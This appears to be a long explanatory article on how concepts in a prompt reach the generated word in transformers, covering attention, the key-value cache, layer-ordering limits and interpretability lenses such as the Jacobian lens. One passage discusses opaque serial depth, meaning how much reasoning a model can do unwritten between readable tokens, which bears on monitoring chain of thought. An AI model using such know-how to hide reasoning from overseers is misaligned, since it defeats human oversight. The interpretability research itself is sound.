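# How concepts in a prompt reach the word a language model is generating

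## How a transformer carries information from a prompt to the next word

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary, picks one entry, adds it to the end, and repeats. Almost all current models use the transformer architecture, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a separate internal state for each piece of the text and computes each new word from the last piece's state.

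Anything the model has worked out elsewhere in the text must therefore reach that last state before it can affect the next word. For example, a prompt may mention a monument near its beginning, and the model may represent the monument's city at that point, long before it has to produce the city's name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find out whether such a concept reaches the place where the model produces the next word, at what depth in the network, and along what path. Part of the answer follows from the architecture alone, which lets information move only in certain ways.

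### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model will normally continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the inside of a transformer to people with no background in the field.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each word as one token, so "The" is at position 1, "Colosseum" at 2, "is" at 3 and "in" at 4.

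For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed. In Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma's case), and every layer adds something to it. The running vector at one position is that position's residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a single layer as two additions:

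h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

h stands for the states at all positions, Attn for the layer's attention module, and MLP for its multilayer perceptron. The formula leaves out some steps that rescale the numbers. Each layer adds to the stream, so the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. A concept that layer 6 writes into the stream is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it.

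At the bottom of the stack of layers, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the token, and by the top it encodes a prediction of the next token. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers between the bottom and the top as gradually enriching the stream with information the model has computed. The city where a monument stands would be an example. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding early, to the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

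### What attention moves and what MLPs do

The same MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and uses another matrix to return it to its original size. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, so an MLP at position 2 might well turn a representation of the Colosseum into a representation of Rome, but it cannot move that representation to position 4.

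Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. To update position 4, a head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position from 1 to 4, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. If the four scaled scores are 0, 3, 0 and 1, the weights are about 4%, 81%, 4% and 11%. The head mixes the four value vectors in those proportions, so about four fifths of the mixture comes from "Colosseum". It then multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position 4.

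Keys and values come from different matrices, so a high attention weight shows only which token a head copied information from. The value and output matrices determine what information it copied. For example, a head could put 81% of its weight on "Colosseum" and copy only the fact that the word is a noun.

### The position that produces the next word

A transformer computes a prediction at every position. At position 2 it predicts what follows "The Colosseum", and at position 3 it predicts what follows "The Colosseum is". During generation, the model uses only the prediction at the last position, which is the producing position, because the prompt already supplies the words that follow the earlier positions.

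The model computes the first generated word at the last position of the prompt. It computes "Rome" at the position of "in". In a chat application, the last prompt token is often a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, so the first word of the reply comes from the state at that marker.

The model now appends "Rome" to the text at position 5. The token vector for "Rome" goes up through all the layers, and the model uses the result to predict the next word. The model therefore computes each word at the position of the word before it, just as it computed "Rome" at the position of "in". To influence the whole answer, a concept from the prompt has to reach a new position for each word the model generates.

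### Why the states of the prompt stay fixed

Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because a mask sets the attention weights on all later ones to zero. The state at position 2 after the first layer therefore depends only on the first two tokens. After the second layer, it depends on the first-layer states at positions 1 and 2, which depend only on those same two tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Appending "Rome", or a thousand further words, changes none of these states. The model's learned weights also stay fixed during generation. Gurnee and colleagues use the one-way effect of the mask when they trace small disturbances through a model, because a disturbance at one position can alter the final states only at that position and later ones.

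When a question follows a long passage, the model computes every state in the passage without access to the question. The question cannot change those states, but it can affect which of them later positions attend to and what information those positions take from them.

Because earlier states never change, the software that runs a model stores their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new word. In Gemma 3-4B, this cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token. Later positions read from the cache and add their own entries at the end without changing existing ones.

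Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache holds no information beyond the text, because the text and the model's weights determine every number in it. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream by fixed matrices, plus a rotation of the keys that encodes position. This argument holds at any depth, including the bottom, where the states are just the token vectors. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, they generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most probable token, and the two outputs were identical.

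The cache stores results the model has already computed. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" does not include the word "Rome", but after several layers a state at position 2 may encode it in a form that a later position can copy. If the cache is deleted, the model repeats the computation and arrives at the same state.

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the model's internal states. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues added vectors for concepts such as "cats" to the middle layers of an open model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped adding the vectors but kept the cache, and the injected concepts still shifted the model's later answers. The cache therefore contained information that wasn't in the text, and recomputing the cache from the text would have erased the concept.

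### The ordering rule

The mask restricts which positions can supply information. A second restriction concerns depth, and it is the less intuitive of the two.

A head in layer 7 computes its keys and values from the residual stream as layer 6 left it, and a head in layer 6 computes its own from the stream as layer 5 left it. So if layer 6 adds a representation of Rome at position 2, that representation first appears in the keys and values of layer 7. In general, later positions can read a state that the model writes at layer l only from layer l + 1 on. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out this limit early, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state it formally in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*: the computation at position t and layer l can reach the state at position t′ and layer l′ only if t′ < t and l′ < l.

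In a model with ten layers, the producing position could read the representation of Rome only in layers 7 through 10. Even if the model computes position 500 long after it cached the layer-6 result from position 2, the first six layers at position 500 cannot read that result. No later position can read a result that appears only in layer 10, because there is no layer 11. Wang and colleagues note that the output of the top layer never enters the cache.

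The result can get back to the lower layers only if the model turns it into a word. The token vector for that word then enters at the bottom of the next position, and all ten layers can work on it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes attention as carrying information from lower layers to higher ones, and the generated token as the only channel from higher layers to lower ones, with a capacity of no more than about 17 bits per token.

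Every step from one internal state to the next goes up a layer, whether or not it also moves to a later position. A chain of internal states therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, so a long text does not by itself allow a long chain of unwritten reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) built on this observation to measure the longest stretch of computation between two points that a person could read, such as two generated tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this length is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer.

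Small models trained on artificial tasks show this limit. Fan and colleagues trained transformers to follow short programs that repeatedly changed the values of a few variables. Each change depends on the result of the last one, so each new value can appear only at a higher layer than the one before, and after enough changes there are no higher layers left. With three variables, a standard four-layer transformer got 33.7% of the answers right, and doubling its layers raised that to only 47.4%. A variant that lets every layer read a blend of all the layers at earlier positions scored 99.1%. Tirosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer models that had to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. The standard model could track up to six rearrangements but was guessing from twelve on, even with eight times the usual training. A model of the same depth that passed its output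 distribution on to the next position solved every length up to sixteen. The models in both studies had to answer without writing down any intermediate steps, which is when the limit should reduce accuracy.

Larger pretrained models have this problem too. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on two-step questions, where the model has to identify one thing before it can look up another. In some failures, the model completed the first step too late for the remaining layers to do the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

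Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. The whole text is available in advance during training, and since no state depends on a deeper state at an earlier position, the hardware can compute each layer for all positions at once. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction brings no benefit during generation, when the model has to produce one word at a time. Their own design removes it by combining the top-layer state at each position with the token vector that enters at the next, so a result from a late layer can reach the early layers without first becoming a word. Their billion-parameter models came close to or matched standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text.

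Outsiders can't easily tell how far some commercial models depart from the standard design. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once; OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of the technique. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that looping adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. If that is all Astra's loop does, each repetition counts as extra layers and the ordering rule applies to the longer stack. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", so the stack may not be much longer.

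### Direct, relay and text routes

Suppose again that layer 6 of a ten-layer model has written a representation of Rome at position 2. Under the two restrictions, this representation can reach a producing position by three kinds of path.

On the direct route, the producing position attends directly to the position that holds the concept. For example, a head in layer 8 at "in" attends to "Colosseum" and copies the representation of Rome. Alternatively, a head in an early layer might copy only the monument's identity to "in", and an MLP there might then derive the city. In that case, the model forms the concept of Rome at "in" instead of copying it from "Colosseum". Both mechanisms produce the same word, so we can't distinguish them from the output alone.

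On the relay route, attention heads copy the concept to one or more intermediate positions before it reaches the position where the model generates the next word. For example, a head in layer 7 copies it from "Colosseum" to "is", and a head in layer 8 or above copies it from "is" to "in". The word at the relay position does not need to be related to the concept. Each stop requires at least one more layer, so a relay with two stops needs at least three layers above the one where the concept first appeared. Once the model has started generating an answer, the positions of the generated words can also act as relays.

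The text route carries information through the generated word. The model writes "Rome", and the token vector for "Rome" becomes the input to the first layer at position 5. This is the only route back to the early layers and the only one a person reading the output can follow. This route loses any information that isn't expressed in the word. If the state at position 4 contained the Colosseum's age as well as its city, only the city would be carried forward by "Rome".

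Routes can also combine. For example, a concept may reach position 4 by a relay and be output there as a word, which the model then reads directly when it generates later words.

### Counting the possible paths

The ordering rule allows an exact count of the direct and relay paths. Suppose the concept is at position 2 after layer 6, and the model is computing the word after "Rome", so the producing position is 5. The concept has to move three positions in the four remaining layers.

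In each of those layers, the information can stay at its position, carried by the residual stream, or jump forward any number of positions. A path is therefore a list of four non-negative whole numbers, one per layer, that add up to 3. With m layers left and n positions to cross, there are C(n + m − 1, m − 1) such lists, the number of ways to place m − 1 dividers among n steps. Here m = 4 and n = 3, so there are C(6, 3) = 20 paths.

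Four of the 20 paths make a single jump of three positions, in layer 7, 8, 9 or 10. Another twelve stop once, at either "is" or "in", with six ways to choose the two layers for the jumps in each case. The last four stop at both words and use three of the four layers. The count excludes the text route and doesn't distinguish between the many heads in each layer, any of which could make a given jump.

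The totals grow quickly. With 40 layers left and 10 positions to cross there are 8,217,822,536 paths, of which 40 are direct.

The formula counts the paths that the wiring allows, so these figures don't show how much of the information relays actually carry. A path carries a concept only if, at every jump, some head puts weight on the right position and its value and output matrices preserve the concept. Training may have produced heads that do this for only a few paths. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from a similar graph, whose nodes are the states at each position and whose edges are the model's operations. For each prediction, they keep only the nodes and edges that contributed most. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace paths through a graph they build by fixing the attention weights and MLP activations at their values for one input. Both methods have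 to depend on the input, since the same model with the same 20 paths available may use different ones for the next prompt.

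## What it means for a concept to be available, and how it is measured

To find out which of these paths carry a concept, researchers first have to decide what it means for a concept to be available at a position. Suppose a middle-layer state at "Colosseum" has something to do with Rome. This could mean any of four things:

- The concept is *decodable*: an outside observer can recover "Rome" from the numbers in the state.
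- It is *readable*: the state holds Rome in a form that the model's own later components can use.
- It is *in use*: the representation of Rome in this state changes the word the model is producing now.
- It is *spoken*: the model writes "Rome".

Claims that a concept is decodable, readable, in use, or named in the output each need their own evidence, because a concept can have any of the first three properties without having the next.

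### Four claims that come apart

An observer can decode the top layer's output, but later positions cannot read it because it never enters the key-value cache. At "Colosseum", for example, an observer could decode the model's guess at the next word, perhaps "is" or "was".

Whether a concept is readable can depend on which component reads it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages with regular line breaks. When the model continued a passage, it broke its own lines at roughly the right column, so some component must have been reading the character count. But the count did not appear in the Jacobian lens, a method described below that lists the words a state tends to make the model say. The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, in the form that the lens detects, and the line breaks did not move. When they instead asked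 the model for the line length, number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The line-breaking components could read the count whether or not it appeared in the lens, but the components that answer questions apparently needed it in the form that the lens detects.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that a concept can be readable without being used. The model saw a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the positions of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but only the answer about authors depended on it. The model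 must have used some other representation of the language to continue the passage in Spanish.

A model can use a concept without naming it. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer became "6".

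Sometimes all four claims hold at once. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens at the colon before its answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When its representation of "Soccer" was swapped for that of "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

### Linear probes

The simplest way to show that a concept is decodable is to train a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts, some with the concept and some without, and records the state h at one layer and position. The probe is a weight vector w and a number b, fitted so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe also works on new texts, the state contains information that distinguishes the two groups.

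Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may recover information the model encodes but does not use. A probe may also detect a different concept from the one it is labeled with. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes a set of text pairs meant to capture whether a text has moral content at all. The set's most serious flaw was that its pairs contrasted moral with immoral texts, so both halves had moral content. A probe separates such pairs perfectly while measuring the wrong thing, and only human checking revealed the mistake.

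A probe's results also depend on the token position where it is trained. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Henry, found that models encode the harmfulness of a request at the last token of the instruction, but encode refusal at the last of the tokens that follow it. A probe trained at only one of these positions could miss the concept encoded at the other.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

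A lens turns a state into a ranked list of words, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own unembedding to a middle layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the state at layer l, norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Lincroft and colleagues obtained "France" and "Paris" from a layer-20 state this way. If a word is near the top of the list, the state already points in the direction that would produce that word at the output.

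A list of nonsense shows much less, since the state may hold the concept in coordinates the logit lens doesn't read. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which the lens favored certain tokens regardless of content, gave unreliable readouts in early layers, and failed entirely on BLOOM and OPT. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that the model answers with "red" through the intermediate concept of Mars. In the lower 58% of the layers, the lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

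The tuned lens tries to correct for the change of coordinates. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and a bias vector to adjust the state so that the unembedding's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If this works well at layer 10, a linear map can predict the model's eventual word from the state at that layer.

But the tuned lens can guess a word correctly before the model has computed it. On the Mars prompt, it ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onward, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The lens had learned what usually follows from such states, so it skipped the intermediate step, "Mars". In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from its bias vector, which is the same for every input.

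### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts in a form that the model could put into words. A small change to one entry of the state at layer l and position t shifts the final-layer states at t and later positions. In the Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, the entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final-layer state at position t′ per unit change in entry j of the layer-l state at position t.

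The J-lens averages these matrices:

J_l = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

E stands for the average over all source positions t, all target positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. The prompts were sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the readout is:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

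In effect, J_l replaces all the layers above l with a single linear map. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

A toy model shows why the extra matrix can help. Suppose states have two entries, and the unembedding scores "Rome" by the first entry and "Paris" by the second. Layer 6 stores Rome in the second entry and Paris in the first, and the layers above swap them. For the state (0.2, 3), the logit lens ranks "Paris" first, with a score of 3. The average Jacobian swaps the entries, so J_l h_l is (3, 0.2), and the J-lens correctly ranks "Rome" first.

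A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many texts keeps the general tendency. A word that ranks high in the J-lens is therefore evidence that the concept is readable, in a form that would lead the model to say the word in many contexts. It cannot show that the concept affects the present output, because J_l is the same matrix for every prompt. For example, "Spanish" was just as prominent in the lens when the model's continuation didn't depend on it.

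The J-lens also doesn't separate all the routes from the previous section. It excludes the text route, because the text of each sequence is fixed while the Jacobian is computed, but its average combines the contributions of the direct and relay routes.

#### Effects on the same position and on later ones

Averaging over all t′ at or after t mixes a state's effect on the word right after its own position with its effect on words further on. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built two variants. The self-only lens uses only the pairs with t′ = t and turns off attention between positions, which makes it conceptually similar to the logit lens. The future-only lens uses only pairs with t′ > t, so it isolates what a state makes available to later positions. This is the relevant measure when the concept is in the prompt and the model is generating a later word.

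In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses a factual question to explain why future tokens matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model recalls basketball at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as Chicago. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear soon afterward, so a lens that considers only the next word is less likely to detect it. Nanda reports that the self-only variants beat the logit lens only slightly in the numerical tests, and he attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to including future tokens.

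A third variant holds the attention weights fixed while computing the Jacobian. In the default version, a change at one position can alter which positions later heads attend to. Fixing the weights leaves only the effect on the content that heads copy. Gurnee and colleagues found broadly similar results for all the variants. They usually took the target state from the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

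Pairs of positions contribute unequally to the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these paired a position with itself or a close neighbor, although only 128 of the 8,256 pairs with t′ at or after t in a 128-token sequence pair a position with itself. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. A prompt word with a faint effect on one distant answer therefore contributes little to the average. Refitting the lens on only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at finding intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the lens's short-range and long-range abilities by masking pairs of nearby positions,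 but the two improved and worsened together.

#### How well the J-lens works

The J-lens and the tuned lens both reduce the upper layers to a linear map. The tuned lens obtains its map by regression, which Nanda describes as predicting what the model will probably be thinking about by the final layer, given its current state. That prediction includes associations that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect of strengthening a concept very slightly, too little to set off that further processing.

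Yan and colleagues prove that this difference would disappear if the states followed a Gaussian distribution and the average future final state were a smooth function f of the present state h alone. The average Jacobian would then equal the slope of the best linear regression, Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹. In a real model, later states also depend on the rest of the context. The Jacobian holds that context fixed, whereas a regression can include the effects of whatever usually accompanies the concept, so there is still a good reason to prefer the Jacobian.

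Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets, though it was only modestly ahead of the logit lens on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the sets.

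The researchers also tested whether the model relies on the form of a concept that the J-lens detects. They obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, then split it into a sparse combination of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when the model had to name an item it was thinking of, replacing this part with another concept's J-lens part put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder instead, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. These results are better evidence of readability than the lens's word lists alone.

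Other researchers have had mixed results replicating this work. Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In a forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. One of the post's measures was the rank of the correct answer, where a poor result is less surprising because the J-lens also predicts the next word poorly in Sonnet 4.5. But it also did worse on the task that should have favored it. The number of sequences used for the post's lens, first 30 and then 150, is unlikely to explain the failure by itself, because 10 were enough to outperform the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have the same structure.

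Even where the J-lens works, it lists only single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a number such as twenty-two may have no token of its own. The list doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other, and at some positions it makes no sense to a human reader. J-lens directions also account for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's states, so an uninformative readout is weak evidence that a state is empty.

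### Changing a state to see what depends on it

To show that a concept is in use, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace a state with one from another run and measure the effect on the output. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, did this in three runs. First they ran a model on "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel" and saved the state at "Bagel" in every layer. Next they ran it on "The color of a cherry is" and recorded its score for "brown". Then they repeated the second run with the saved "Bagel" state in place of the "cherry" state at one layer. The effect at layer l is:

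Δ(l) = score for "brown" in the patched run − score for "brown" in the original run

A large positive Δ(l) shows that the difference between the two states at that layer can change the answer, but not that the layer already holds the color. Patching near the bottom of the model is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, and the remaining layers can still compute the color brown from "bagel". A small effect is also ambiguous. At a high layer, the relevant information may already have been copied to "is" from the original "cherry" state in the layers below, so the replacement comes too late. Patching also replaces everything in the state, not only the concept.

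The swaps of "spider" for "ant" and "Spanish" for "French" are narrower. Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly a state points along the J-lens vectors of the two words, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken middle concept produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

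In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the middle concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. If the first exchange worked only because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both should take effect at the same depth. The exchanges show that the model used the concept, but because they covered every position in the prompt, they don't show which position supplied it or by which route.

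Attention knockout tests the connection between two positions. Researchers set the attention weight from a later position to an earlier one to zero in a chosen range of layers. If the model then no longer gives the right answer, the answer depended on that connection in those layers. This is the most direct test of whether the producing position gets information straight from the prompt, and the next section reports the results.

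Knocking out attention to one word also raises the weights on the others. In the Colosseum example, a head at "in" gave weights of 4%, 81%, 4% and 11% to the four words. If we block "Colosseum" before the softmax, the remaining weights must sum to one, so they become about 21%, 21% and 58%. The head now copies mostly from "in" itself, and some of the damage to the output may come from this unusual mixture rather than from losing the information about Rome. If the output doesn't change, the model may still be using information from "Colosseum" that was copied to other positions below the blocked layers or that travels through a relay.

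### The layer bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to map where readable concepts appear in Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. Below about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. In layers from about 38 to 92, which the paper calls the workspace layers, the readouts show abstract concepts. Above 92, they show the word the model is about to produce.

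In one example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the readout across a range of middle layers. In the final layers, the top-ranked entry was "edly", the fragment the model had to write next.

Three measurements over many texts support the division:

- **Next-token accuracy.** The J-lens almost never matches the model's next word in the early layers. Its accuracy ticks up at the start of the workspace, rises slowly through it, and jumps in the last few layers.
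- **Kurtosis.** This statistic is high when a few words score far above all the rest. It stays near zero for the first third of the layers, rises from there, and falls again near the top.
- **Persistence.** In the middle layers, the word that ranks first at one position often ranks first at nearby positions too. In the early and final layers, this happens little more often than chance would predict.

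The J-lens vectors themselves also fall into three blocks when the researchers compare the vectors' geometry between layers. The boundaries are probably less sharp than they appear from the numbers, because the transition is gradual in some models and sampling only some of the layers makes it look more abrupt.

A calculation can unfold over many layers within the workspace. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top of the readout was 21 around layer 71, 42 around layer 79, and 49 only in the final layers. Under the ordering rule, a later position could read 21 in more layers than 42, and would have hardly any layers left to read 49.

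#### Is the early gap in the model or in the lens?

All of these measurements depend on the J-lens, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret the gap below layer 38. Early layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain some in a form that the J-lens fails to detect, since it approximates everything between an early layer and the output with one linear map.

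One experiment tested whether the model's own processing changes at layer 38. It filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the token vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. It then measured, without using the J-lens, how close the resulting state was to the state for each country alone. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The model's processing does change around that depth, but settling on one interpretation is not the same as concepts first becoming readable.

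Other evidence suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the J-lens itself. Yan and colleagues calculated two sources of error for Qwen3-8B, one from the curvature that a linear map can't reproduce and one from the non-Gaussian distribution of the states. Both were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output, which would make early readouts fail even if the concepts were there. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty, describes the R-Lens, a modified version by Blank and colleagues that limits the error that accumulates when computing the Jacobians. The R-Lens gives cleaner readouts in earlier layers.

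This leaves it uncertain at which layer later positions can start copying a concept from the prompt. If the concept first becomes readable at layer 38, they can copy it only above that layer. But if it is already readable at layer 25 in a form the J-lens misses, attention heads may have copied it well before it appears in the readouts.

### Other accounts of stages across depth

Henry tracks decodability with no reference to the words a model might say. For each concept, he collects 250 pairs of contrasting texts, takes the state at the final token, and computes a separation score at every layer:

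S(l) = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The score's numerator is the distance between the average states of the two groups, and its denominator measures the spread within the groups. The score often rises and falls more than once from the early layers to the late ones. Henry divides the layers at the low points between peaks and calls each segment a Concept Allocation Zone. Across 35 models and seven concepts, such as negation, sentiment and credibility, a concept had 2.20 zones on average.

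The first version of the paper, from May 2026, made stronger claims than the second, from August. It reported that concepts peak in a fairly consistent order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.473, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. In the second version, the recomputed correlation was 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Henry also withdrew his conclusion that zones at similar depths correspond across different architectures, and left that question to later work. He no longer describes the shift between zones as an abrupt phase transition, and he dropped a claim about how instruction tuning moves concepts. None of the seven predictions he had published in advance now counts as confirmed.

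The order of concepts may not be pure noise. A companion study with 17 concepts found a median correlation of 0.404, and the original seven reach 0.43 if depth is measured at the tallest peak instead of the highest-scoring zone. But a result that depends so much on the choice of peak is a poor basis for saying where a concept forms. After Henry rebuilt the data, the main peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL moved from 60% to 94% of the depth.

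The zones also can't confirm or refute the bands in Sonnet 4.5, because the zones cover every layer by construction and a zone's score doesn't predict how much the model depends on it. They do show that some groups of text are already separable in the first one or two layers, particularly when the concept comes with telltale words. So differences can be decodable in layers much earlier than those where the J-lens finds readable concepts.

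*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) studied a later stage, the choice of an answer, by applying the logit lens to multiple-choice questions. It found a layer at which the ranking of the options suddenly settled. Before that layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. On most of the question sets, the layer was 56% of the way through a Llama model and 80% of the way through a Granite model. The logit lens detects only what is already in output form, so the models may have selected an answer earlier and translated it into a letter at this layer.

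Almeida and colleagues used patching to compare specific concepts with their broader categories. In six models, the specific concept had its effect at a lower layer than the category did in about 61 to 78% of cases. This fits the idea that the models identify the particular thing before its category, though patching effects at low layers may partly reflect the word itself.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the three bands. They trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and followed the directions from which each lens draws its prediction. Through the layers, these directions changed quickly at first, then slowly, then quickly again. On average, the three phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In two of the larger models, the trained lens ranked the model's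 final prediction first at about 20% of positions in the first layer, where the logit lens almost never did. Some of these matches are probably guesses from the current token, since a first-layer state contains little else and many words are usually followed by the same word.

Lombardo and colleagues track the prediction of the next word, not the concepts behind it, so their boundaries may not match those in Sonnet 4.5. They also compared models of different sizes. In deeper models, the first and last phases grew by only a few layers, while the middle phase took up most of the added depth. If the workspace behaves the same way, it would begin at a lower percentage of the depth in a deeper model, and Sonnet's figures of 38 and 92 percent would be poor guides to its boundaries there.

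## The layers at which the prompt is read directly

The J-lens readouts don't establish at which layer a later position can begin to copy a concept from the prompt. Attention knockout can narrow this down without a lens.

### Factual prompts in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Beats Music is the subject here, and the other words express the relation, ownership. The researchers tested two older English models, GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, each on about 1,200 factual sentences that it had completed correctly.

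Information that can't cross in one layer may cross in the next, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several neighboring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They moved this window of layers up through the model and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. When the last position could not attend to the subject in the middle-upper layers, the probability fell by up to 60%, which would take an answer from 50% to 20%. When it could not attend to the other words, the largest drop was 35 to 45%, in lower layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does, whichever of the two comes first in the sentence.

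This order makes sense because the residual stream at the last position, where the model generates the next word, has to encode that the next word should name an owner before any head there can retrieve one. Geva and colleagues accordingly describe this position as querying the subject.

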